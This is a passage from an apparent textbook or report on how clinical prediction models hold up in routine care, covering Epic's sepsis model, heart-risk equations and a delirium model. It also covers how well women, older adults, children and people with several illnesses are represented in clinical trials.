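In most of the studies described so far, no doctor saw the model's predictions while treating the patients. A tool in daily use has to work with whatever data staff have entered so far, even if laboratory results are late or missing. It also scores everybody on the ward, not only people who met a study's entry rules. Observing a tool in routine care gives a better idea of what a hospital would gain by adopting it.

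A prediction tool in use can change the outcomes it predicts. If an alert leads a doctor to treat someone early and this prevents the illness, the correct prediction counts as a false alarm. If an alert leads staff to order the test that defines the illness, the records may gain a case that might otherwise have gone unnoticed, and the alert counts as a correct prediction. Si, Collins and colleagues (2026) warn in *From bedside to bench* that prediction tools can change testing patterns and doctors' behaviour, and they want developers to plan from the start to monitor such effects.

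In *AI for Health Care Quality and Patient Safety*, Xu, Veillard and Kong (2026) reviewed 275 publications and found that only 13 recorded any measure of workflow and only 20 compared results between groups of patients. Such measurements and comparisons are probably even rarer in the literature as a whole, because the reviewers gave priority to publications that mentioned prospective evaluation, deployment or similar topics.

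### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the body's organs. About a third of the patients who die in American hospitals have it, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which supplies record-keeping software to more than half of American hospitals, released a model meant to warn staff before sepsis sets in. The model is a logistic regression that gives every inpatient a score from 0 to 100 several times an hour. Epic built and checked it on 405,000 patient encounters and reported a C-statistic of 0.76 to 0.83.

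Karandeep Singh, Andrew Wong and their colleagues tested the model on 38,455 hospitalizations at the University of Michigan in 2018 and 2019, where its C-statistic was 0.63. At the hospital's alert threshold, a score of 6, it flagged 18% of hospitalizations but missed 67% of sepsis cases. Only 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis, so staff would have had to evaluate eight patients to find one case. The model flagged only 183 sepsis patients whom doctors had not given timely antibiotics, or 7% of all patients with sepsis.

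In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* (2021), Singh blames the gap on how Epic defined sepsis. Epic counted every case billed as sepsis, although billing habits differ between hospitals, and dated its onset from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Singh did not call Epic's analysis wrong, but said its definition matters less to patients. According to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Epic replied that a higher alert threshold would suit doctors and nurses better because it would produce fewer false positives. But a higher threshold would also raise the share of missed cases above 67%, and the C-statistic of 0.63 does not depend on the threshold.

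Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how much a sepsis prediction model's accuracy depends on the timing of the predictions counted. They calculated the accuracy three times on 77,582 Michigan hospitalizations, 4.9% of them with sepsis, changing only which predictions they counted.

| Predictions counted | C-statistic | Sepsis cases caught | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
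|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before the criteria and before any order suggesting treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Before doctors had acted, patients the model flagged were no more likely to have sepsis than other patients. In 85% of the sepsis cases, staff had ordered a blood culture, a lactate test, antibiotics or fluids before the patient met the criteria. The model uses antibiotics as a predictor, so some of its apparent ability to predict sepsis came from doctors already suspecting it.

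The C-statistic of 0.47 may be slightly too low, because Kamran and colleagues gave each hospitalization its highest score in the period they counted. Patients with sepsis typically met the criteria 5 hours after admission, while the others typically stayed for 86 hours, giving them far longer to reach a high score by chance. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) criticises validation studies for not examining such choices thoroughly, and reports published C-statistics for this model from 0.47 to 0.83.

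The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a comparison of nine hospitals with more than 800,000 patient encounters. The model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more people with several illnesses. The researchers suggested that sepsis is harder to tell apart from other problems in patients who are already very ill.

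### The second version

Epic released a new version of its sepsis model in 2022. It combines many decision trees and lets each hospital tune the model on its own past patients. Epic reported C-statistics of 0.83 to 0.86 at three sites. Wong, Currey and colleagues tested the new version on 227,091 hospital encounters at four American health systems, just after each had started using it (*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2026).

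| Health system | Encounters with sepsis | Cases that began in the emergency department | C-statistic | Score that catches 60% of cases | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 5.9% | 39% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 7.1% | 44% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.7% | 72% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 2.2% | 60% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

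The old version's C-statistics at the same sites ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. The new version also lost little accuracy when Wong and colleagues counted only predictions made before clinicians showed signs of suspecting sepsis, with C-statistics of 0.80 to 0.90. It was most accurate at sites where most cases began in the emergency department. Sepsis that develops in people already ill in hospital is harder to predict, and the two university hospitals had more of it.

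An alert threshold of 37 catches 60% of sepsis cases at Emory, but the threshold has to be 14 to catch the same share in Michigan. Staff would have to respond to 21 to 35 alerts, depending on the site, to find one patient who would develop sepsis within 12 hours. Epic also advises against using scores from the first hour of a stay if the patient has no blood count yet. In Michigan, this rule excluded 30% of the sepsis cases from the test.

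All four systems had tuned the model first, so the study tested whether Epic's procedure produces a useful model when a hospital applies it to its own patients. It did not test one unchanged formula in new populations. Wong and colleagues say they cannot judge the untuned model.

The paper also acknowledges that the alerts may have influenced the outcome. Its definition of sepsis requires a culture and antibiotics, both of which an alert encourages doctors to order. Against this, it notes that sepsis was no more common than before the new version arrived, and that staff had already been receiving alerts from the old one. But if the old alerts had already led to extra orders, a steady rate would not rule out the problem. The comparison between the versions may also favour the new one, since its alerts reached staff while the old model ran silently.

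A silent test, in which nobody sees the scores, avoids this. For *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026), Dutta, McMurry and colleagues trained the second version on about 250,000 encounters in the Mass General Brigham hospitals and then ran it silently for almost six months. On 198,494 new encounters, its C-statistic was 0.89 under the sepsis definition that Wong and colleagues had used, which is within the range Wong and colleagues found at their four live sites. This suggests that the alerts had not inflated the live results by much.

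The results of the silent test also depended strongly on the definition of sepsis. For the same patients and scores, the C-statistic was 0.85 under the definition American public health officials use to track sepsis and 0.94 under the one used in a federal measure of hospital quality. The number of cases ranged from 2,366 to 5,832 depending on the definition.

The choice of patients had an even larger effect. Two thirds of the encounters were emergency visits by people who went home the same day or soon after, and hardly any of them had sepsis. Among people admitted from the emergency department, the C-statistic was only 0.75. Including the many low-risk visitors widened the case mix and raised the C-statistic, but the higher figure does not help a doctor on a ward.

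### Heart-risk equations

Heart-risk equations estimate the chance of a heart attack, stroke or similar event, usually within ten years, and doctors use them to decide who should take a statin, a drug that lowers cholesterol. The Framingham equations were based on data from one town in Massachusetts. *Discrimination and calibration performances of non-laboratory-based and laboratory-based cardiovascular risk predictions* (2025), a systematic review, reports that a widely used version of them overestimated risk in Australia, Germany, the United Arab Emirates and a cohort from four American communities. Most of the equations in the review still ranked people well by risk, with a median C-statistic of 0.74 in external validations.

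In 2013, American cardiologists replaced the Framingham equations with the Pooled Cohort Equations, built from several research cohorts that began between the 1940s and the 1980s. The new equations also overestimated risk. Among 298,276 American patients aged 40 to 79, they did so substantially in every racial and ethnic group, according to *Performance of the American Heart Association's PREVENT Equations* (2025).

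Much of the overestimation probably arises because fewer Americans smoke than when those cohorts began, and more take drugs for blood pressure and cholesterol. The equations may also contribute by prompting treatment. In a hypothetical example, an equation correctly predicts that a group of people has a ten-year risk of 20% without treatment. If half of them start a statin because of that prediction, and the drug lowers their risk by a quarter, only 17.5% of the group will have an event, so the equation will seem to overestimate the risk.

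The American Heart Association published its successor, PREVENT, in 2023. The development sample was about 3.3 million American adults aged 30 to 79 with no known cardiovascular disease, drawn from research cohorts and health records. The equations include kidney function, leave out race, and account for the chance that a person will die of something else first.

On the same American patients, PREVENT ranked people about as well as the Pooled Cohort Equations, and its predicted risks were much closer to the actual ones in every group. This is a fairly easy test, because the patients came from the same country and from recent years. Other tests gave more mixed results:

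- **China.** *Validation and Recalibration of PCE, China-PAR, and PREVENT Models* (2026) found that PREVENT was accurate for women but underestimated men's risk. The Pooled Cohort Equations overestimated risk in the highest-risk group, and so did China-PAR, a model built in China. Being developed in the right country was therefore not enough to make a model accurate.
- **Asian Americans.** In *PREVENT Equation Performance in Asian and Native Hawaiian and Other Pacific Islander* groups (2026), the C-statistic was 0.76 for White patients and 0.77 for Asian patients. The ratio that compares average predicted and observed risk was 0.84 for White patients and 1.18 for Asian patients, so the errors ran in opposite directions. Among Asian groups it varied from 1.04 for Southeast Asian patients to 1.39 for Korean patients, a difference that a single "Asian" category hides.
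- **A narrower age range.** *Prognostic value of PREVENT, PCE, and social determinants of health* (2026) followed 1,998 people, 55 of whom died of cardiovascular disease within ten years. PREVENT had a C-statistic of 0.77, against 0.71 for the older equations. Without the people under 40, the values fell to 0.73 and 0.67, as one would expect when patients are closer in age. With so few deaths, all four figures are imprecise.
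- **Surgical patients.** *Application of predicting risk of cardiovascular disease events equations* (2026) used PREVENT to predict heart complications after chest surgery. The scores were related to some complications in women but to none in men. This was a different event over a much shorter period, so the result says little about the equations' intended use.

*Heterogeneous competing causes of death and transportability of the PREVENT equations* (2026) notes that PREVENT has underestimated risk in Black patients, veterans, poorer people and those with Medicaid or no insurance. It suggests that one reason, not yet demonstrated, is how PREVENT handles other causes of death. The equations put cancer, overdose, suicide and injury into a single category, whose mix reflects the development sample, where cancer dominated. In a group with many deaths from overdose or injury, the adjustment would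 be wrong, and the predicted heart risk would be too low.

Some of the reported underestimation may come from how researchers measure observed risk. Many use the Kaplan-Meier method, which treats people who die of other causes as if they had left the study and could still have a heart attack. Suppose 10 of 100 people have a heart attack and 20 others die of something else first, both at steady rates. The actual risk is 10%, but the Kaplan-Meier estimate is about 11%, so a correct prediction looks slightly too low. The error is larger in groups where more people die of other causes, which may include some of the groups in which PREVENT seemed to do badly.

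### A delirium model at a second hospital

Delirium is sudden confusion that is common among older hospital patients and often goes unnoticed by staff. Friedman, Parchure and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning Multimodal Model for Delirium Risk Stratification*, built a model at the Mount Sinai Hospital in New York from the records of patients aged 60 and over who were outside intensive care. It combines test results and vital signs with words from nurses' and doctors' notes. Its strongest predictor is whether the patient knows who and where they are and what day it is. Since February 2023 the model has scored patients daily, and a specialist team uses the scores to decide whom to test first with a standard bedside assessment.

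A later study ran the model without retraining at Mount Sinai Morningside, another hospital in the same health system. Yesil (2026) summarises the results in *AI Delirium Model Survives External Hospital Testing*. The C-statistic was 0.91, compared with 0.94 at the first hospital, even though the Morningside patients were older (a median of 76 years against 73) and differed in ethnic make-up, reasons for admission and rates of dementia. On the Tufts scale, the model lost about 7% of its ranking ability, which is between the Tufts team's median losses for closely related and related samples.

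About three in four flagged patients at Morningside and four in five at the first hospital did not have delirium. A false alarm does less harm here than with sepsis, because it leads to a bedside test instead of antibiotics, but it still takes staff time. With the model in use, the share of tests that found delirium rose from 9% to 20% at Morningside and from 4% to 17% at the first hospital. The first hospital's team found 519 cases in 3,031 tested admissions, compared with 184 in 3,992 before. The later patients were also sicker, so the model can't account for the whole increase, but it probably helped the team find many more cases with fewer tests.

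The C-statistics are less convincing than the case counts, because the model influenced who got tested. In a hypothetical example, 100 of 1,000 patients have delirium, and a model flags 200 patients, 60 of whom have it. Staff test everyone the model flags but only a tenth of the others, so they find 4 of the remaining 40 cases. The records then show 64 cases, of which the model flagged 60, so its sensitivity appears to be 94% when it is actually 60%.

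The accuracy reported from live use at the first hospital seems to count untested patients as free of delirium. The reported figures (83% of cases caught, 90% of other patients correctly left unflagged, and 19% of flagged patients with delirium) imply roughly 540 cases among 19,615 admissions, close to the 519 the team found in the 3,031 admissions it tested. When Friedman and colleagues tested the model on older records, in which every patient had been assessed regardless of risk, the C-statistic was 0.82, which is probably more accurate than 0.94. The Morningside figure of 0.91 may have the same flaw, if the team there also tested high-risk patients first. If so, the similar results at the two hospitals partly reflect similar testing habits. Testing a random sample of low-risk patients at both hospitals would show how well the model's ranking carried over.

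### What had changed in each test

The three cases differ in how many things changed between development and use.

| | Epic's first version, in Michigan | Pooled Cohort Equations, in recent American patients | Delirium model, at Morningside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | Another hospital | More ethnic groups | Older, but in the same health system |
| Timing | Onset dated from clinical criteria, not from the doctor's first order | Ten years ahead in both | Daily scores in both |
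| Outcome | Clinical criteria instead of billing codes | Heart attack and stroke in both | Delirium, apparently by the same assessment |
| Years since development | Three to six | Decades | At least three |
| Result | Ranking much worse | Ranking reasonable, risks too high | Ranking nearly the same |

Only the Epic studies separate these influences well enough to compare them. Changing the timing alone lowered the first version's C-statistic from 0.87 to 0.47 in the same Michigan patients. Changing the definition of sepsis raised the second version's from 0.85 to 0.94 at Mass General Brigham, a change about as large as the difference between the four health systems that Wong and colleagues studied. An evaluator's choices can therefore affect the C-statistic as much as a move to different patients does, so a fall from the developer's figure does not by itself mean that the new patients caused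 it.

For the heart-risk equations, the era and population changed, but the outcome and timing stayed much the same. As in the aneurysm experiment, the equations still ranked people by risk mostly correctly but were no longer well calibrated. Doctors who relied on the Pooled Cohort Equations could therefore offer statins to people whose risk was lower than predicted.

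## Surveys of who takes part in clinical trials

Researchers build and test many prediction models on trial data, as in the schizophrenia and brain injury examples. When trials leave out a group of patients, a model can't learn from that group, and nobody can use the data to measure its accuracy for them. Surveys of trial participants measure how few women, children, older adults and people with several illnesses take part, and give some evidence about why.

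### Measuring representation

The participation-to-prevalence ratio is a group's share of a trial's participants divided by its share of the people who have the disease. A ratio of 1 is exactly proportional, and researchers often count anything from 0.8 to 1.2 as proportional. Neiberg, Leng and colleagues (2026), in *Are older adult research participants representative of the general population?*, calculated such ratios for 3,671 people in 19 studies of older adults at Wake Forest University in North Carolina. People aged 75 or over made up 18% of the participants but 29% of local residents aged 60 or over:

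participation-to-prevalence ratio = 18% / 29% = 0.62

About 62 people in this age group took part for every 100 expected in a proportional sample. For people aged 65 or over, the ratio was 1.0, so whether the studies look representative depends on the age limit.

Neiberg and colleagues compared participants with local residents, which is reasonable for studies of diet and exercise. For most trials, the right comparison is with patients, and using it can reverse the result. *Inclusion of older adults in UK clinical research* (Patel, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) reports that people over 85 made up 3.2% of recruits to British studies but only 2.4% of the population, a ratio of 1.3. But disease is much more common at that age. In Britain, 14.3% of people over 85 have heart failure, compared with 6.7% of those aged 76 to 85 and 2.9% of those aged 65 to 75. Combined with the census figures, these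 rates imply that people over 85 make up at least 24% of heart failure patients over 65. They made up only 10% of the recruits over 65 in heart failure studies, a ratio of about 0.4 at most.

Cancer researchers often instead use the enrolment-incidence ratio, which divides a group's share of participants by its share of new cases. The two measures can differ. Suppose equal numbers of men and women develop a cancer, but women live with it twice as long. Women are then half of new cases but two thirds of patients, so a trial with 50% women has an enrolment-incidence ratio of 1 and a participation-to-prevalence ratio of 0.75.

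Where trials recruit also affects these ratios. *Equity and representation in oncology clinical evidence for FDA-approved treatments* (Cheng, Li and Mao, 2026) compared participation in the trials behind cancer drugs approved by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) with new cases in an American registry. The ratio for Asian and Pacific Islander participants was 1.50, even though the study excluded cancers that are more common in Asia. Many of these trials recruit patients in Asia, so the ratio does not show that Asian Americans get more than their share of trial places.

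A proportional sample can also be too small to be useful. If a group makes up 3% of patients, a trial of 500 people with a ratio of 1 includes 15 of them. If a fifth of those have the outcome, a model has three cases from which to learn to predict risk in that group.

### Women

Cheng and colleagues analysed 329 trials with 164,726 participants that supported approvals between January 2018 and November 2024. They calculated the ratio of each sex's share of participants to its share of patients. Excluding cancers that mainly affect one sex, such as breast and prostate cancer, they found a ratio of 0.83 for women and 1.12 for men, based on 98 trials. These ratios imply that women were roughly 41% of patients and 34% of participants. The ratio for women rose by about 2% a year, and at that rate it would take about nine years to get from 0.83 to 1.

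Women's participation was proportional, however, in phase 1 trials (1.02), skin cancer trials (1.08) and trials for accelerated approval (0.98), a faster route for drugs that meet an urgent need. The shortfall for women was also much smaller than the shortfall for Black patients, whose ratio was 0.26.

*Advocating for collaboration among key partners to promote diversity in clinical studies* reports that women made up 51% of participants, on average, in the trials behind American drug approvals from 2014 to 2019. It also reports shares above 50% for eye, gut and bone diseases, and about 40% for cancer, heart and kidney disease. These shares don't account for how many of the patients with each disease are women. Osteoporosis mainly affects women, so a trial of it with 55% women could still have too few. If most patients with a disease are men, a trial with 40% women could be proportional.

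Emergency research has one of the lowest ratios. In four trials of a cardiac arrest treatment that circulates the patient's blood through a machine, the ratio for women was 0.48, according to Petkovic, Pardo Pardo and colleagues (2025), in *Health Equity in Systematic Reviews*.

People disagree, even within the European Medicines Agency (EMA), which evaluates medicines for the European Union, about whether such shortfalls affect treatment. In a presentation on the agency's website, de Vries argued that any bias in including women is too small to be clinically meaningful. Researchers routinely check whether men's and women's bodies process a drug differently, and the differences rarely change the recommended dose. In September 2026, however, the EMA announced ten priorities for change in *Women are missing from medicines development* (2026). De Vries's argument is about doses, but whether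 a risk model works for women depends on how each predictor relates to the outcome in women, which researchers can check only with enough female patients.

Very few UK trials include pregnant women. EconoTimes' *UK Regulator Announces Women's Health Programme After Trial Evidence Gaps* (2026) describes an analysis of 4,616 UK trial applications, of which 1.1% included pregnant women and 0.6% included breastfeeding women. The applications date from 2019 to 2023, according to Quotidiano Sanità's *Farmaci e dispositivi medici. La Gran Bretagna prova a colmare il divario* (2026). The UK's medicines regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA, 2026), gives a slightly lower figure for pregnancy, "fewer than 1%", and adds that only 33% of trials approved in those years included women of childbearing potential.

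These are percentages of trials, not participants, and many of the trials concern diseases that pregnant women rarely have, so the percentages cannot be read as ratios. But the pattern also appears outside Britain. *A decade of clinical trials in Italy (2016–2025)* found that pregnant and breastfeeding women were the least represented of the groups it considered vulnerable. Their inclusion peaked in 2020, when doctors urgently needed evidence on covid-19.

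### Older adults

The British figures come from the Year of Birth project, which collects participants' birth years from studies supported by the National Institute for Health and Care Research, the main public funder of health research in England. Patel and colleagues analysed 455,734 people recruited between 2022 and 2024.

The published share of people over 85, 3.2%, is the second-year figure from a table covering all the studies, down from 3.8% in the first year. The paper's counts for the 455,734 recruits give higher shares, 5.2% in the first year and 4.6% in the second, probably because the table uses a larger total. The share fell by either measure. The number of recruits over 85 rose by 6%, from 10,726 to 11,401, while total recruitment rose by 20%. The number of studies reporting birth years also grew, so part of the change may come from a different mix of studies.

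Recruitment varied much more between medical specialties than between years.

| Specialty managing the study | Recruits over 85, 2022–23 | Recruits over 85, 2023–24 |
|---|---|---|
| Ageing | 22.7% | 40% |
| Stroke | 12.4% | 17.4% |
| Respiratory disease | 15.6% | 13.8% |
| Dementia and neurodegeneration | 6.3% | 4.9% |
| Cancer | 2% | 3.1% |
| Diabetes | 1.2% | 1.6% |
| Mental health | 0.2% | 0.2% |

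The dementia figures stand out most because dementia becomes far more common with age. In mental health, the 0.2% was 13 people in the first year and 32 in the second. About a quarter of the studies with usable data recruited nobody over 65.

For cancer, Cheng and colleagues found a ratio of 0.86 for people aged 65 or over, and it declined slightly over the period. In trials for accelerated approval, the ratio was only 0.64, although women's participation was proportional. The 0.86 is based on 110 trials, because fewer than half of the adult trials reported how many participants were 65 or over. It also combines people of 66 with people of 86, and the North Carolina studies suggest that the oldest patients are the most likely to be missing.

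### People with several illnesses

Multimorbidity, having two or more long-term conditions, is harder to survey because trials seldom report it. Radulescu, Prizeman-Green and colleagues (2026), in *Prevalence and representation of comorbidities and multimorbidity in randomised controlled trials*, searched for every trial of sepsis treatment in adult intensive care published since 1992. Of the 591 trials, 209 (35%) reported how many participants had any other illness at the start, and four of those reported how many had two or more. Over 60% of patients in British intensive care have two or more.

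Many trials listed conditions one at a time, without reporting how many participants had more than one. If 40% of participants have high blood pressure and 30% have diabetes, the share with both could be anywhere from 0% to 30%. Without the actual share, it is impossible to calculate a participation ratio for multimorbidity. These lists also omit the correlations between illnesses, which anyone validating a prediction model on similar patients would need.

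Nearly 80% of the 209 trials excluded people because of at least one other illness. The 382 trials that reported nothing may have been stricter or looser. They were smaller on average and less often had a public protocol. The odds that a trial reports other illnesses are rising by about 8% a year.

Another kind of survey applies a trial's entry rules to ordinary patients and counts how many would qualify. *A Digital Tool for Clinical Evidence–Driven Guideline Development* (Mumtaz, McMinn and colleagues, 2025) cites a review that did this for 305 trials, all in physical illness. In half of these trials, the rules would have excluded over 75% of patients with the disease, most often because they were old, had other significant illnesses or took other medicines. This measures only the effect of the written rules, and recruitment can narrow the group further.

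Mumtaz and colleagues built software that makes such counts easier. It holds the records of 1.17 million patients of British general practices. The user chooses one of 128 conditions and enters a trial's entry criteria, and the software compares eligible and ineligible patients by age, other illnesses, prescriptions, hospital admissions and deaths. The team designed it for people who write treatment guidelines, but model developers could also use it to see which patients a trial sample leaves out.

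### Children

Of the 329 cancer trials, 21 (6.4%) were paediatric, with 4,084 participants, or 2.5% of the total. Cancer is rare in childhood, so this low share does not show that children are underrepresented. The number of children matters more than their share, and because the 4,084 were spread over several cancers and treatments, few are available for any one model.

A ratio is also a poor guide for children because it is 0 for any medicine with no trial in children, whether ten children a year take the medicine or ten thousand. Doctors often prescribe children medicines that companies have tested only in adults, adjusting the dose for weight or age.

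Adult cancer trials sometimes exclude teenagers who have the same disease. In 2020 the FDA issued guidance on the minimum age for cancer trials, which Oakes (2020) describes in *FDA finalizes guidance on broader cancer trial eligibility*. The Italian survey found that a significant share of trials involved minors or people unable to consent, and that only pregnancy was still widely seen as too risky. These findings suggest that research on children meets less resistance than research in pregnancy.

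### Why people are missing

Of the 209 sepsis trials, 30 set a maximum age for participants, between 60 and 90. The North Carolina studies also had upper limits, between 79 and 90, even though they were about ageing. Excluding people with poor kidney function or several prescriptions can also keep older people out. *Innovative design and modelling to improve sex and gender analysis* criticises eligibility criteria that lack a scientific justification, especially those based on female reproduction.

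Many protocols also let investigators turn away anyone they consider unsuitable, without saying which conditions count. A survey of published criteria cannot measure the effect of such a clause, since two hospitals can apply it differently. In the cardiac arrest trials, women were still underrepresented after researchers accounted for the written criteria. Petkovic and colleagues suspect wider inequalities in emergency care, so investigators' discretion is only one possible explanation.

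NovaMedica's *FDA Guidance* notes that trials requiring frequent visits to a particular hospital place an extra burden on participants. Innovative Health Initiative's *The patients missing from clinical research* adds that caring responsibilities have kept women out. In the North Carolina figures, about 80% of participants had some college education, compared with 24% of older residents. Education is an unlikely entry criterion, so most of this gap probably arose from who heard about the studies, who volunteered and who could attend.

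People with dementia, delirium or severe sepsis may be unable to consent to a trial, so a relative or other representative must decide for them, often quickly. Children need their parents' permission. Patel and colleagues also list cognitive impairment and difficulty understanding health information among the obstacles for older people. A trial that accepts only people who can consent for themselves will exclude many of the sickest patients, even if it has no rule about severity.

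**Commercial incentives.** People over 85 made up 2.4% of recruits in commercial studies and 3.5% in other studies. Among the cancer trials, industry sponsorship was also associated with underrepresentation. Citeline's *Cancer Trials* reports that sponsors worry frailer patients will make a drug look less effective. However, 93% of the cancer trials had industry funding, so there were few others to compare them with.

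Researchers have often excluded all women of childbearing age from trials for fear of harming unborn children. A company that does this avoids the risk of such injuries and lawsuits during the trial. But women will still become pregnant while taking the medicine after approval, and their doctors will have little evidence to guide them.

### The case for narrow entry rules

Some exclusions protect participants. ACRP's *FDA Urges Industry to Broaden Clinical Trial Diversity Efforts* (2019) gives the example of people with reduced kidney function, who may be more susceptible to a new drug's side effects. Other exclusions make a trial more efficient, because the number of participants it needs rises with the square of the outcome's standard deviation. If a more varied group raises the standard deviation from 10 to 14 points on a symptom scale, the trial needs about twice as many people to detect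 the same benefit.

Deaths from unrelated causes have a similar effect. In a hypothetical trial, a drug cuts heart deaths from 10% to 7.5%, and the researchers count deaths from any cause. The table shows how many patients each arm needs for an 80% chance of detecting the benefit at the usual significance level.

| Patients | Heart deaths without the drug | Other deaths | All deaths, without and with the drug | Patients needed in each arm |
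|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few other illnesses | 10% | 2% | 12% and 9.5% | About 2,400 |
| Many other illnesses | 10% | 15% | 25% and 22.5% | About 4,500 |
| Many other illnesses and a higher heart risk | 20% | 15% | 35% and 30% | About 1,400 |

The second row gives the argument for excluding people with other illnesses, and the third row shows its weakness. People with several illnesses often have a higher risk of the event the drug prevents, so if the drug works equally well for them, including them can make the trial smaller. The strength of the argument for narrow eligibility rules therefore depends on the disease.

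Strict eligibility criteria are one reason fewer than 5% of cancer patients join trials, although more than 70% are willing, according to RAPS's *FDA finalizes three guidances to broaden cancer clinical trial eligibility*.

One compromise is to admit frailer patients as a separate group and leave them out of the main analysis. The FDA offered sponsors this option in draft guidance in 2024. It would keep the extra noise out of the drug's main result while still letting researchers collect data on frailer patients. The separate group could also be used for domain validation of any prediction model built on the main trial.

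### The rules in late 2026

US law calls for representative trials, but the requirement is not yet in force. A 2022 act requires companies to submit a diversity action plan before a pivotal trial, the kind used to support approval. According to Crowell & Moring's *After Trump Executive Orders, FDA Removes Diversity Guidance From Website*, the plan must set enrolment goals by age, sex, race and ethnicity and explain how the company will meet them. The requirement applies only to trials that begin enrolling more than 180 days after the FDA publishes final guidance on the plans, according to AgencyIQ's *FDA pulls diversity action plan guidance, other diversity programs after executive order*.

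The FDA has not issued final guidance on diversity action plans. It published a draft in June 2024, removed it from its website in January 2025 after executive orders against diversity programmes, and restored it the next month under a court order. DecenTrialz's *FDA Diversity Action Plan in 2026* (2026), by a company that recruits trial participants, reports that the deadline for a final version passed in June 2025 and that in July 2026 some members of Congress pressed the agency to act.

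The FDA's nonbinding guidance *Enhancing Participation in Clinical Trials* (2025) recommends ways to enrol a representative population. According to King & Spalding's *FDA Issues New Guidance for Enhancing Participation in Drug Clinical Trials* (2025), the guidance omits "diversity" from its title but covers more characteristics than the earlier drafts, including where people live. According to DecenTrialz, it also covers other illnesses and organ function.

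FDA issued three more documents on cancer trials in July 2026. *Cancer Clinical Trial Eligibility Criteria* (2026), on laboratory values, acknowledges that entry criteria are "sometimes more restrictive than necessary". The other two cover how well patients can function in daily life and which medicines they may take. Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Finalizes Three Guidances to Broaden Cancer Clinical Trial Eligibility* (2026) reports that trials should accommodate medicines patients need for other illnesses. If companies follow this advice, it should help people with multimorbidity more directly than diversity action plans would, because the plans' required goals do not cover other illnesses.

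In the European Union, the Clinical Trials Regulation requires participants to reflect the people likely to use the medicine. According to EMA's *Women's health*, the agency's quarterly reports show whether trials involve women, men or both. This is a weak check, since a trial with 490 men and 10 women would count as involving both. The agency plans to publish a roadmap on medicines for women by the end of 2026, based on ten actions chosen at a workshop in September. These include better enrolment of women, support for including pregnant and breastfeeding people, and measurable targets.

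International guidelines shape trials in all these places. Under the current good-clinical-practice guideline, ICH E6(R3), sponsors should not exclude groups unnecessarily, though some early trials may need less varied participants. Under a paediatric guideline, ICH E11A, companies may extrapolate from adults to children instead of repeating every trial if the disease and the response to treatment are similar enough. ICH E21 supports including pregnant and breastfeeding people in trials.

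The UK regulator published its Women's Health Programme for 2026 to 2030 on 16 November 2026. Its aims, none of which is an enrolment target, are to support innovation, improve the information women receive, strengthen the evidence on differences between the sexes, and involve women in the agency's decisions.

Journals can also demand better reporting. According to *Who is in your trial?*, the journal *Trials* has required since January 2026 that every protocol it publishes include a table showing which participants the researchers expect and why. The table covers age, sex, gender, ethnicity, socioeconomic status and location. It does not have to cover other illnesses, so researchers can meet the requirement without reporting how many participants are likely to have multimorbidity.

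## Comparisons of trial participants with patients in routine care

A group's absence from trials matters for prediction only if its members differ from the participants in ways that affect the outcome. Surveys of who takes part can't show whether they do, so researchers have compared the outcomes of trial participants with those of ordinary patients who had the same disease.

### What a model cannot learn about a missing group

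*A Review of Generalizability and Transportability* (Degtiar and Rose, 2022) lists the conditions for applying a study's estimate of a treatment effect to another population. One is that every kind of person in the new population who might respond differently had some chance of being in the study. A cancer trial without African American patients breaks this condition only if race changes the treatment's effect. Another is that the researchers measured every characteristic that changes the effect and is more common in one population than in the other.

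Pajouheshnia, Groenwold and colleagues (2019) point out in *When and how to use data from randomised trials* that applying a risk model built on trial participants to people the trial excluded requires assuming that the predictors relate to the outcome in the same way in both groups.

The model must extrapolate for people outside the trial's range. Suppose a trial enrols people aged 50 to 75, and the fitted model adds 0.05 to the linear predictor for each year of age. If a 75-year-old has a risk of 10%, the model predicts a risk of 19% for an otherwise identical 90-year-old. But if the effect of age doubles after 75, the true risk at 90 is 33%. The trial data fit both possibilities equally well.

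A model can't learn that a predictor works differently in a group missing from its training sample. For example, an abnormal D-dimer is weaker evidence of a clot at 85 than at 50. A developer can let the D-dimer weight change with age, but needs data from old people with and without clots to estimate the change.

The baseline risk can also be wrong. If people who were too ill to join the trial have the outcome more often, for reasons not among the predictors, their predicted risks will be too low.

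The trial has no data that could reveal these errors, and having a few members of the group is not much better. In a trial of 2,000 people with the 3.2% share of over-85s that Patel and colleagues reported for British studies, 64 participants are over 85. If 13 of them (20%) have the outcome, the margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.20 × 0.80 / 64) = 0.098

or about 10 percentage points either way. The true risk could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to 30%, so the data could not show that a model predicting an average of 12% for these people was wrong, or that one predicting 28% was. Ranking is just as hard to check. A model with a true C-statistic of 0.70 in this group could easily score between 0.53 and 0.87. And if half of the 64 had some characteristic that made no difference to their risk, it could appear to multiply their odds by anything from 0.3 to 3.4.

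Halving the margin of error on the average risk would take four times as many people over 85, which would require a trial of 8,000 people. Pajouheshnia and colleagues say that a reliable validation needs at least several hundred outcomes. At a 20% risk, even 200 outcomes would require 1,000 people over 85, and so a trial of more than 31,000. A trial that large would still include only those over 85 who were well enough to join.

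### Cancer trials imitated in routine records

Researchers can imitate a trial using the records of ordinary patients, a method called trial emulation. They select patients who resemble the trial's participants and compare those who received the new treatment with those who received the older one. Doctors do not choose treatments at random, so the researchers give more weight to patients whose treatment was unusual for someone like them. This makes the two groups similar on every characteristic in the records, but not on anything the records leave out.

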